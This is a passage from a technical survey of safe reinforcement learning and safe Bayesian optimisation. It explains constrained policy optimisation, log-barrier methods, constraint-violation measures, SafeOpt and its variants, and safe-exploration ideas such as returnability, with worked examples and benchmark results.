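3. It looks for the change Δ that increases the return the most, subject to two conditions. The predicted cost, C(π_k) + bᵀΔ, must not exceed ξ. The new policy must also stay within a *trust region*, meaning that its action probabilities may differ from the old policy's by at most a set amount δ (measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence).
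4. If no change meets both conditions, because the policy is too far over the limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most. This is the recovery step.
5. It checks the proposed step against the estimates from the data and shortens the step until it meets the conditions.

The trust region is necessary because the algorithm predicts the new policy's cost from data that the agent collected with the old one. The more the two policies differ, the less reliable the prediction. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error for an exact version of step 3:

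C(π_{k+1}) ≤ ξ + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected future cost in any one state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the expected cost to exceed the limit by 140, so it guarantees little if the limit is 25. To leave a margin for errors, Achiam and colleagues also increased the cost by a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

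Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point robot, four-legged robot and humanoid. In one task, the reward encouraged the robot to run in a wide circle, but the safe region was narrower than the circle. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every test. The ordinary multiplier method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or undershot it along the way. These tests mostly measured the padded cost, which CPO was constraining. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty weight of 1, it incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

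The recovery step can permanently lower the return. Wagner and colleagues give a small example where the agent can reach a reward only by passing through a state in which one action has a cost. The best policy enters that state and avoids the costly action. With a cost limit of zero, CPO's recovery steps never make the agent more likely to enter the state, because entering it increases the expected cost. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of entering, its final return is at most half of the best possible.

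### Keeping the learner inside the limit

With any of the methods described so far, the agent can exceed the limit during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn from trials under a limit on expected total cost, and they credit only one, which is not CPO, with a proven guarantee of safety during training.

*Barrier methods* are designed to provide such a guarantee. A penalty method reacts to costs that have already occurred, whereas a barrier makes each extra unit of cost more expensive as the agent gets closer to the limit, and infinitely expensive at the limit itself. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a logarithm for this in their algorithm LB-SGD. In the notation of this section, the agent maximises

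J(π) + η log(ξ − C(π))

where η sets the strength of the barrier. The effective price of a small increase in cost is η/(ξ − C(π)). With η = 1 and a limit of 25, the price is 0.1 when the cost is 15, 1 when it is 24, and 10 when it is 24.9. A multiplier that starts at 0, by contrast, is still at 0 when the cost first reaches 25.

A large step could still jump over the barrier, so LB-SGD limits the length of each step. No update may cover more than half the remaining distance to the limit. If the limit is 25 and the current policy's expected cost is 15, for example, the next policies may have expected costs of at most 20, then 22.5, then 23.75, so they never reach the limit. The algorithm calculates the step length from a pessimistic estimate of the remaining distance and an upper bound on how sharply the cost function curves.

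Usmanova and colleagues proved that with high probability every policy the agent tries stays within the limit. The proof requires the designer to supply a starting policy that is under the limit by a known margin, and to know the bound on curvature. Near the limit, there must always be some direction that reduces the cost. The measurements must also become more precise as the agent approaches the limit, so the agent needs more runs there. In the general case the number of measurements grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error may take 128 times as many. The method may settle on a local optimum. The guarantee covers only the policy's expected cost, so single runs may still go over the limit.

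Usmanova and colleagues tested the method on a large problem in Safety Gym, a set of tasks OpenAI released in 2019 in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They trained a policy with about 588,400 parameters on camera images, first with a large goal area and then with a smaller one. They used three robots and repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds. With a multiplier method, costs rose quickly when the goal shrank, because the multiplier had to adjust. With the barrier, costs stayed within the limit after the switch, but the final reward was slightly lower. The test supports the method in practice but not the proof, since the cost estimates came from a learned model with errors that the proof does not cover. The initial safe policy came from training on the easier task, so a robot without a safe policy could not use the method in this way.

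Usmanova and colleagues also trained CPO on both versions of the task, for 10 million steps with two of the robots and 100 million with a four-legged one. CPO failed to meet the limit on every robot and task, as Safety Gym's creators had found in 2019. It had tracked the limit closely in its original paper, but it did not do so in Safety Gym.

### Cost at the end and cost along the way

Safety-Gymnasium replaced Safety Gym in 2023 and is still widely used. Its tasks have a default cost limit of 25 per run. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to 0, since they consider a positive limit wrong where any violation is catastrophic. They trained ten existing algorithms and their own, SB-TRPO, for 20 million steps each, with five random seeds. SB-TRPO resembles CPO but has no separate recovery step, and each update has to achieve only a set fraction (they used 75%) of the largest possible cost reduction.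 The table shows averages over the last 50 runs of training on a task in which a point robot has to reach goals among many hazards.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Runs without any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian (multiplier) | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian (multiplier) | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO) | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
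| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

None of these methods came close to the cost limit of zero. The agents with more violation-free runs mostly earned less reward, and CPO's agent was the safest in the table partly because it did little of the task. SB-TRPO kept most of PPO-Lagrangian's reward with less than half of its cost, but violated the constraint in about one run in three. The differences are uncertain because PPO-Lagrangian's reward varied by ±2.2 between seeds. Wagner and colleagues did not address safety during training because they assumed that training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no damage.

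When the limit was raised to 15, the older methods used the extra allowance. On the easier tasks, they became much less safe but earned little extra reward.

A limit on total cost also does not fit every method. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for algorithms that constrain cost at each step, which doesn't translate directly into a limit of 25 per run. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, these algorithms had substantially fewer violations than an unconstrained learner and kept a competitive reward.

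The most informative recent evidence on training comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark that runs on graphics processors and reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, which makes 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained algorithms and one unconstrained one (PPO) for 500 million steps in each setting, with ten seeds. They counted a final policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test runs was below 25. Selected results:

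| Method | Settings where the final policy was safe | Settings where it had the highest reward of the safe policies |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O (a penalty that grows while the limit is broken) | 71% | 8 |

PPO-Lagrangian looks close to reliable in this table, but Tomilin and colleagues also measured the cost during training for the last four methods, on the easiest level. They report the average amount by which the cost exceeded the limit over all of training, as a fraction of the limit. In the task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, all four methods ended within the cost limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess in that task was larger than the cost limit itself, which was 25. FOCOPS barely learned to walk, so its staying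 within the limit is weak evidence that it learns safely.

P3O learned fastest on average and exceeded the limit the most on almost every task. On every task where either the PID multiplier or the ordinary one exceeded the limit, the PID multiplier did so less, as Stooke and colleagues intended. In two navigation tasks all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably, because the agent had to find out which behaviours were unsafe. In two other tasks no method ever exceeded the limit, but the unconstrained learner's final policy stayed within it too, so those tasks do not test safety at this limit.

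All of these comparisons are more reliable with more seeds. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval around a final score extended about 90% above and below the average. With five seeds it extended 22%, and adding more narrowed it only slowly.

A *safety filter* can reduce violations during training by checking each action before the agent takes it and replacing those it classifies as unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filters greatly reduced or eliminated training violations on Safety-Gymnasium, and that the agents performed at least as well as those trained with constrained algorithms. But the filter needs a way to identify unsafe actions, and Wagner and colleagues note that such methods typically need an accurate model of the system.

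### Violations that cancel out

Theorists often assess a learning algorithm by adding up C(π_k) − ξ over all the policies it has tried. With costs of 40, 30 and 20 and a limit of 25, the sum is 15 + 5 − 5 = 15, because the safe third policy cancels part of the earlier violations. An algorithm that alternates between costs of 40 and 10 has a total of zero after every pair, so it looks safe by this measure even though half its policies break the limit.

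Efroni and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that when each policy's cost minus the limit is added up, policies under the limit cancel out the violations of others. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that crashes into a wall. Driving very carefully in the next run does not make up for the crash. Researchers can instead count only the positive part of each term, so that a policy under the limit adds zero. With a limit of 25, costs of 40, 30 and 20 then give a total violation of 20, and alternating between 40 and 10 adds 15 for every pair of policies. This total is called the *strong* violation, and the total with cancellation is called the *weak* violation.

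Until recently, the guarantees for multiplier methods covered only the weak total. Some algorithms based on linear programming had guarantees for the strong total, but they are harder to use on large problems. The two totals differ because the multiplier oscillates. In the delivery robot example, the multiplier keeps moving above and below 0.15, so the robot switches between the slow route, which costs 10, and the fast one, which costs 50. The average cost can converge to 25 while three policies in every eight cost 50. The theory then guarantees safety for a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the past policies at random, but most of the harm may come from the policies over the limit.

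To stop the oscillation, Müller and colleagues added two terms to the Lagrangian. One is a small bonus for randomness in the agent's choice of actions, and the other makes the multiplier shrink slightly at every update. With the bonus, the delivery robot prefers a particular mix of routes at each value of the multiplier, so a small change in the multiplier changes the mix a little instead of switching the robot from one route to the other. They proved that the latest policy, and not just the average, then converges to the solution for any number of constraints. For unknown environments, they built an algorithm whose strong violation grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average violation per run goes to zero. In their simulations of small environments, the standard algorithm did not achieve this. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov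 Decision Processes* (2023) had already presented a method with this kind of guarantee, but it took more computation.

The bound on total constraint violation for Müller and colleagues' algorithm grows as T^0.93, where T is the number of runs. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved this to √T. Leaving out constant factors, the two bounds for a million runs are about 380,000 and 1,000, or 0.38 and 0.001 per run.

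These proofs apply to environments with a finite number of states, not to the neural networks in the benchmarks. For the networks, the excess cost that Tomilin and colleagues measure is similar to the total violation bounded in the proofs, since a cautious policy late in training doesn't reduce it. Both measures use a policy's average cost, so they don't show when a single run exceeds the limit. The √T bound also allows violations in the early runs, when the algorithm has the least data about which actions are costly.

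## Approving each trial by a pessimistic estimate

A Lagrange multiplier usually reacts only after the agent has broken the limit. Another family of algorithms runs a trial only if a pessimistic estimate of its result is safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these algorithms.

SafeOpt is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which searches for the best input to an unknown function in few trials, using a statistical model to choose each one. An input x can be a medical treatment, a film to recommend or a whole policy. For a robot that balances a pole, x might be two numbers that set how strongly the motor reacts, and a trial would be one run with those numbers.

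Each trial of an input x returns a reading y = f(x) + noise. The agent looks for the input with the highest f(x) and must keep f(x) ≥ h at every trial, so f is both the objective and the safety function. Later versions separate the two and allow several safety functions. The designer supplies a safe seed. SafeOpt assumes that every trial starts afresh, so it does not deal with states that the agent cannot leave. The next section covers those.

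The threshold h applies to f(x), not to the noisy measurement. If the noise is only measurement error, f(x) is the trial's true outcome. If the outcome varies from run to run, f(x) is its average, and a single run of an approved input can still end below h.

### Predicting the result of an untried input

SafeOpt models f as a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a predictive variance for every input. The designer first chooses a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function that sets how closely the results at two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far the resemblance extends. After t trials, the model's prediction for any input x is

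μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t lists the readings so far, k_t(x) lists the kernel values between x and each input already tried, K_t is the matrix of kernel values among those inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The noise variance is σ², and the predictive variance is σ_t²(x). The second formula does not contain y_t, so the predictive variance depends only on which inputs the agent has tried, not on the readings it got.

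Suppose the agent has made one trial, with a reading of 2, a noise variance of 0.01 and a length scale of 1. The model then predicts:

| Distance from the tried input | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 |

The last column is a lower confidence bound, or pessimistic estimate. With a threshold of 0, an input at distance 1 has a mean well above the threshold but a lower bound below it. Comparing the lower bound with the threshold takes both the mean and the predictive variance into account, so a high enough mean can make up for a lot of uncertainty. The rules in a later section limit predictive variance alone, so a high mean cannot make up for uncertainty there.

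SafeOpt uses the interval μ ± √β_t σ, where √β_t is the number of standard deviations on each side. It also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the interval for an input never gets wider. Below, l(x) and u(x) are the lower and upper ends of the interval.

### Which inputs SafeOpt approves, and which it tries

The approval rule needs one more number from the designer, the *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the most that f can change per unit of distance between inputs. If x is already approved, SafeOpt approves x′ when

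l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between them. For example, take inputs from 0 to 14, with h = 0 and L = 1, and suppose that the lower bound at x = 2 is 3. In the worst case f falls by 1 for every unit of distance and reaches 0 at x = 5, so SafeOpt approves every input up to 5.

The agent now chooses one of the approved inputs, and SafeOpt limits the choice to two kinds. A *possible maximiser* is an input whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound among approved inputs, so it could still be the best. A *possible expander* is an input that would lead to new approvals if its true value were as high as its upper bound. The table shows four of the approved inputs.

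| Input | Interval for f | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | no | no |
| 2 | 3.0 to 3.2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1.9 to 3.9 | yes | yes |
| 5 | −1.0 to 2.6 | no | yes |

SafeOpt tries the possible maximiser or expander with the widest interval. Here that is x = 5, which cannot be the best input but could reveal more safe ones. The lower bound at x = 5 is −1, below the threshold, but the estimate from x = 2 shows that f(5) can't be negative if L is right. If the trial raises the lower bound at 5 to 1.5, SafeOpt approves every input up to 6.5.

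Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler rules. GP-UCB, an earlier algorithm with no safety constraint, tries the input with the highest upper bound. SAFE-UCB, their own variant, does the same but only among approved inputs, so in the table it would try x = 3 and have no particular reason to try x = 5, where results look mediocre.

The designer can also do without L. Sui and colleagues mention a version that approves any input whose own lower bound is at least h, which for now would reject x = 5 in the table. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use only this test because they consider L hard to set in practice. They also choose trials differently. One part of their algorithm picks the approved input that would reveal most about whether some input outside the approved set is safe, and another looks for the best approved input.

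### The best safely reachable input

Suppose that in the example f falls to 0 at x = 7, is negative between 7 and 8, and then climbs to 6 at x = 14. The best input to the left of the dip has a value of about 3. SafeOpt can never reach the better region beyond the dip, however many trials it runs and however exact its measurements are. Since f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and is 0 at x = 7, an input x to the left of 7 has a value of at most 7 − x. Even if the agent knew that value exactly, it could approve inputs only up to x + (7 − x) = 7.

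Sui and colleagues therefore promise to find only the best *safely reachable* input. They define the reachable set by starting with the safe seed and repeatedly adding every x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, until no more inputs qualify. Here ε is the error that remains after many noisy trials. With ε = 0.1, the reachable set in the example ends at 6.9. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) has the same restriction.

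A designer who knows a safe input beyond the dip can add it to the seed, and SafeOpt will then explore both sides. Without such knowledge, crossing the dip means risking an unsafe trial. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses the upper bound instead of the lower one to decide which inputs count as safe. This lets it search separate safe regions, but some trials may be unsafe, and the theory limits the total violation without ruling violations out.

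The main theorem about SafeOpt makes four assumptions:

- The inputs in the seed are safe.
- The function changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- The noise averages zero and has a known maximum size.
- The function's *norm*, a number that measures how large and how uneven it is relative to the kernel, is at most a known B.

The designer also chooses a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after enough trials the algorithm's best guess is within ε of the best safely reachable value. The number of trials it needs grows with the size of the reachable set and at least quadruples when ε is halved.

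This guarantee covers the whole search, unlike a limit on the chance of a crash in each run. With δ = 0.05, a search has at least a 95% chance of containing no unsafe trial, however long it lasts.

### Tests on simulated functions, films and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions of two variables, drawn from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithm assumes. They started from 100 random safe inputs on each function and allowed 100 trials. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely tried an unsafe input, whereas GP-UCB tried a number of them. On average SafeOpt came closer than SAFE-UCB to the best reachable value, because SAFE-UCB sometimes got stuck. It ignored inputs on the edge of the safe region whose results were only slightly above the threshold, although trying them would have expanded the region it knew to be safe.

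The second test used MovieLens, a collection of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The safety threshold was the average rating, so recommending a film that the user liked less than average was unsafe. The researchers built the model from other users' ratings. For one user, all three algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given 5 out of 5. The first four films that SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB each recommended scored above the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Over 300 trials, SafeOpt reached slightly more films than SAFE-UCB, and both made unsafe recommendations very rarely. GP-UCB covered nearly all the reachable films, but its recommendations had a lower average rating.

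The third test concerned electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, which can help restore movement after an injury. A bad electrode setting may cause pain and set back recovery. The data came from 351 stimulations in rats, using 126 different settings, and included the muscle response to each stimulation. GP-UCB soon chose a setting with a response below the threshold. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable settings. Their average responses were nearly equal and clearly better than GP-UCB's.

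These comparisons show that the approval rule prevents most unsafe trials, but they are weaker evidence of how SafeOpt would do with a new patient. In the spinal test, the researchers fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations, which a doctor starting treatment would not have. SafeOpt's advantage over SAFE-UCB in the tests was also modest, since the two did about equally well on the spinal data.

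### A guarantee that depends on an unknown number

The theorem holds only if the intervals are wide enough, which depends on the formula for β:

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

Here γ_t measures the most that t trials could reveal about f. Even if γ_t were only 1, at the tenth trial with δ = 0.01 the interval would extend more than 300 standard deviations on each side, and hardly any new input would pass. Programmers have therefore set the interval at a fixed 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations on each side. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that this discards the guarantee, and they infer that Sui and colleagues also used a similar shortcut in their experiments.

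Newer theory gives a much smaller multiplier that a computer can calculate from the data. It is B plus a term that depends on the noise, the tried inputs and δ. Fiedler and colleagues built a version of SafeOpt with this multiplier, so the guarantee holds again if the designer knows B, though they argue that designers can't know it.

The difficulty comes from the definition of the norm. A kernel defines a family of functions, which includes sums of the form f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the norm of such a sum is

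‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ))

The formula requires the weights aᵢ, which are unknown because the function is unknown. The norm also depends as much on the kernel as on the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists norms of about 4.5, 21 and 65 for sin(2πx) between −1 and 1 under three kernels of the same family. Even an engineer who knew the curve exactly would have no intuition for its norm. Trials also leave the norm uncertain, because a finite set of readings gives only a lower limit on it.

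Fiedler and colleagues tested how much a wrong value matters. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and ran every algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The final score in the table is how far the value of the algorithm's best guess is above the threshold, as a share of the highest possible.

| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final score |
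|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (explained below) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The common shortcut, a fixed multiplier of 2, looks fairly safe when averaged over all the functions, but on the worst one more than a quarter of the runs included an unsafe trial. A user has just one function and doesn't know in advance how bad it is. Guessing a high norm doesn't solve the problem, because about two in three runs made no progress at twice the correct norm, and almost a third made none even at the correct value. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of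 such algorithms in practice while that safety depends on a bound on the norm.

### Approval without the statistical model

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the approval rule. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses the last reading y at input x directly and approves x′ if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible size of the noise. If the reading at x = 2 is 3.2 and the noise can't exceed 0.2, then f(2) is at least 3, and with L = 1 and h = 0 the agent may again go as far as x = 5.

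The true value at x is at least y − E, and the true value at x′ can be lower than that at x by at most L · d(x, x′). The true value at x′ is therefore at least y − E − L · d(x, x′), which must be at least h for the trial to be approved. If L and E are correct, every approved trial is certain to be safe.

As in SafeOpt, the Gaussian process still helps to choose among the approved inputs, but a poor model can now only waste trials, not make them unsafe. The designer can therefore safely use narrow intervals, which Fiedler and colleagues think explains LoSBO's better final score. SafeOpt again made unsafe trials when they gave it a length scale four times too long.

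The simpler rule has drawbacks. SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable input doesn't carry over to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, though they did not come across one. Noise can also cause false alarms. If f(x) is just above the threshold, the reading may fall below it and lead someone to stop the machine unnecessarily. Setting E to twice the size of the noise prevents this but makes the agent more cautious.

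Both algorithms normally work on a grid of inputs, which is impractical for more than about three parameters. A grid with 50 values per parameter has 2,500 points for two parameters and about 15.6 billion for six. Fiedler and colleagues therefore offer a version without a grid. LoSBO's approved set is a collection of balls around the inputs already tried, and a standard optimiser can search each ball separately.

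The main objection to LoSBO is that L is unknown too. In the example with the dip, a designer who sets L to 0.5 instead of 1 would let the agent go from x = 2 as far as x = 8, through the whole unsafe stretch. Fiedler and colleagues found L in their tests by examining the complete function in advance and adding 10%, which no user can do. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that SafeOpt's bounds are often conservative and need both a norm and the right kernel, but also that an upper bound on L is not trivial to find.

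A system may also be steepest where it becomes dangerous. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a resting point by a number *a* at each step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 has shrunk to about 0.00005 if *a* is 0.9999 and has grown to about 22,000 if *a* is 1.0001. An L large enough to cover that change would keep the agent from moving at all in the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues make this point about the norm, but it applies equally to L.

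Fiedler and colleagues argue for L because an engineer can understand it. L is the fastest rate at which a result can change when a setting changes, and people who work with a machine often have some idea of that rate. Fiedler and colleagues do not think the agent should estimate L from its own trials, since those trials would already have to be safe.

### Allowing a fixed share of unsafe trials

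The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the safety function. In exchange, it lets up to a fraction α of trials be unsafe, and the designer chooses α. If α is 10%, at most ten of 100 trials may be unsafe.

Their method, SAFE-BOCP, uses the lower confidence bound from the Gaussian process but adjusts the multiplier according to how the trials have gone. It keeps a running score v:

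v_{t+1} = v_t + η(e_t − a)

Here e_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the size of the adjustments, and a is a target slightly below α, which the method calculates from the designer's settings. An unsafe trial raises the score and a safe one lowers it a little. At a score of 0 the multiplier is 0, so the algorithm uses the model's mean with no margin. At 0.95 the multiplier is about 2. At 1 or above it is infinite, and the agent may use only the safe seed until the score falls below 1.

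Suppose the designer allows 10% of 100 trials to be unsafe, starts with a score of 0 and sets η to 2, which makes a about 0.086. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 1.83. The agent must then use inputs from the seed for the next five trials. After that it may explore again, with a multiplier of about 2.2.

A score of 1 forces safe trials, so the score can't rise far above 1 and the number of unsafe trials can't exceed its limit. This guarantee holds for any safety function, however uneven, as long as the agent can tell for certain whether each trial was unsafe. If the safety readings are noisy, it holds only with a probability that the designer sets.

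Zhang and colleagues describe a company that wants to find an effective drug while testing few molecules with side effects. Limiting the share of bad trials makes sense there if the side effects are mild. The method suits film recommendations even better. It does not suit flying a helicopter, because the agent learns caution from unsafe trials, and a single one may destroy the machine.

### Estimating the norm, or avoiding it

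Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, like SafeOpt, aims for no unsafe trials, but it estimates B during the search instead of asking the designer to guess it. After each trial, it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates their norms and sets B to one of the largest. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more like the true one and the estimate gets tighter. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tried inputs, since the function may be smooth there and uneven elsewhere.

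The estimate was too low for two of 200 functions with known norms. On a test function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 did not find the best input in the time available, and with B = 1 it made unsafe trials. The new algorithm found the best input safely. Tokmak and colleagues then changed simulations of six machines, including a lunar lander, to imitate the move to the real world, for example by adding wind. Their algorithm improved existing policies for all six machines without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a low B often made unsafe trials, such as crashing the lander, and with a high B it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new algorithm also tuned two settings of a real pendulum controller in 30 trials, all safe.

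The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the settings in these experiments, the probability that a whole search is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this bound holds only with 99% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like a random draw from the same source as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues admit that this is a prior belief about the function, but argue that assuming a tight bound on the norm is one too, and that theirs at least adapts to the data.

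Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, drop the norm. The designer describes what kind of function to expect, which may include sudden jumps, and the algorithm generates random functions of that kind that fit the readings. The lowest and highest values among them at each input are the bounds. Generating enough functions for a guarantee can take a lot of computation. In one example with 1,000 possible inputs, the standard theory required 21,338 functions, but a method that counts how many of the functions determine the bounds needed 674 in its final round and 1,877 overall.

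On the same type of pendulum, this algorithm made 20 trials with no violation, and the pendulum swung much less at the end than at the start. At the chosen settings, the algorithm guarantees that each trial, considered separately, is safe with a probability of at least 90%. That guarantee alone would allow an average of two unsafe trials in 20. The true risk is probably lower, because the 10% includes cases in which the function leaves the bounds only at inputs that the agent never tries. The result also depends on the designer's description of the function, and Tokmak and colleagues leave open what happens if that description is wrong.

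Wenzel and colleagues, including Fiedler and Tokmak, return to estimating the norm with a stronger theoretical basis. They fit the smoothest possible function through more and more points and calculate its norm each time. These norms rise towards the true one at a rate that theory predicts, so a fitted curve shows where they will level off. In 15 of the 16 tests with a known answer, their upper-bound method gave a value at least as high as the true norm to the precision reported, and in the other it was 0.00007 too low.

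The method needs exact readings on a dense grid, up to 513 points for a function of one variable, all of which must be safe to try. It therefore suits functions that a computer can evaluate without risk, such as a slow control program that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. Wenzel and colleagues tested it on a controller for a simulated chemical reactor and found no violations of the resulting error bound at 10,000 grid points. They leave for future work the conditions of a live trial, where readings are noisy and access to the function is restricted.

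## Safe exploration when actions have lasting effects

SafeOpt assumes that every trial starts afresh, but in most reinforcement learning an action also affects which state the agent is in next. Suppose a drone is 5 metres from a wall and flying towards it at 10 metres per second. If it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever it does next. A rule that checks only the present state would still classify the drone as safe, because it hasn't hit anything yet.

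Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe the missing check: an agent moving through an environment can use a safe state only if one safe path leads to it and another leads away.

### Reachability and returnability

A state is *reachable* if the agent can get to it without entering an unsafe state. It is *returnable* if the agent can get from there back to a set of states already known to be safe, again without entering an unsafe one. Consider a Mars rover on a plain that it knows to be safe, next to four places that are all harmless to stand on:

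| Place | Way in | Way out | May the rover go there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | One move from the plain | One move back | Yes |
| Shallow ditch | One move from the plain | Along the ditch, then up a gentle slope | Yes |
| High ledge | Only up a slope that would tip the rover over | Down a gentle slope | No, it is not reachable |
| Crater floor | Down one side, which is passable | Only up slopes too steep to climb | No, it is not returnable |

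Researchers often call the combination of these two properties *ergodicity*. In the older, classical sense, as Kim and colleagues explain, an environment is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other with positive probability. In safe reinforcement learning, the word refers to moving between safe states only. An environment containing a crater with one exit, where the rover tips over nine times out of ten, may be ergodic in the classical sense but not in the safe one.

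Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic in the classical sense, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Under this assumption, the agent can eventually undo any mistake. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. Safe exploration therefore restricts the agent to behaviour that preserves its ability to return to earlier states.

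### Returning with a chosen probability

Moldovan and Abbeel study an agent that does not know exactly where its actions lead. It has a *belief*, a probability for each possible version of the environment. The agent leaves a home state under an exploration policy, and at a random time someone recalls it. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is acceptable if

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ p

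for at least one return policy, where the designer chooses p. This probability covers both chance events and the agent's ignorance of which version of the environment it is in. For a helicopter and p = 0.98, it means a 98% chance of landing safely when the pilot ends the flight. As with limits on cost, requiring certainty would usually rule out every policy.

Three simpler definitions of safety fail, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with small examples:

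- **A list of forbidden states and actions.** Safety also depends on how often the agent takes an action. A small risk may be acceptable once but not a hundred times.
- **A way back in every possible version of the environment.** The way home may go left in one version and up in the other. A way back then certainly exists, but the agent does not know which one to take.
- **A way back in the average version.** Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average version each push opens it half of the time, so ten pushes almost always succeed. In reality the agent remains trapped half of the time.

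The correct definition is hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no such method is known. Their proof uses a logic problem called 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and requires at least one of them to have the right value. The proof turns each condition into a stage on the agent's way home with three doors, one for each variable, and a door opens only if its variable has the right value. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

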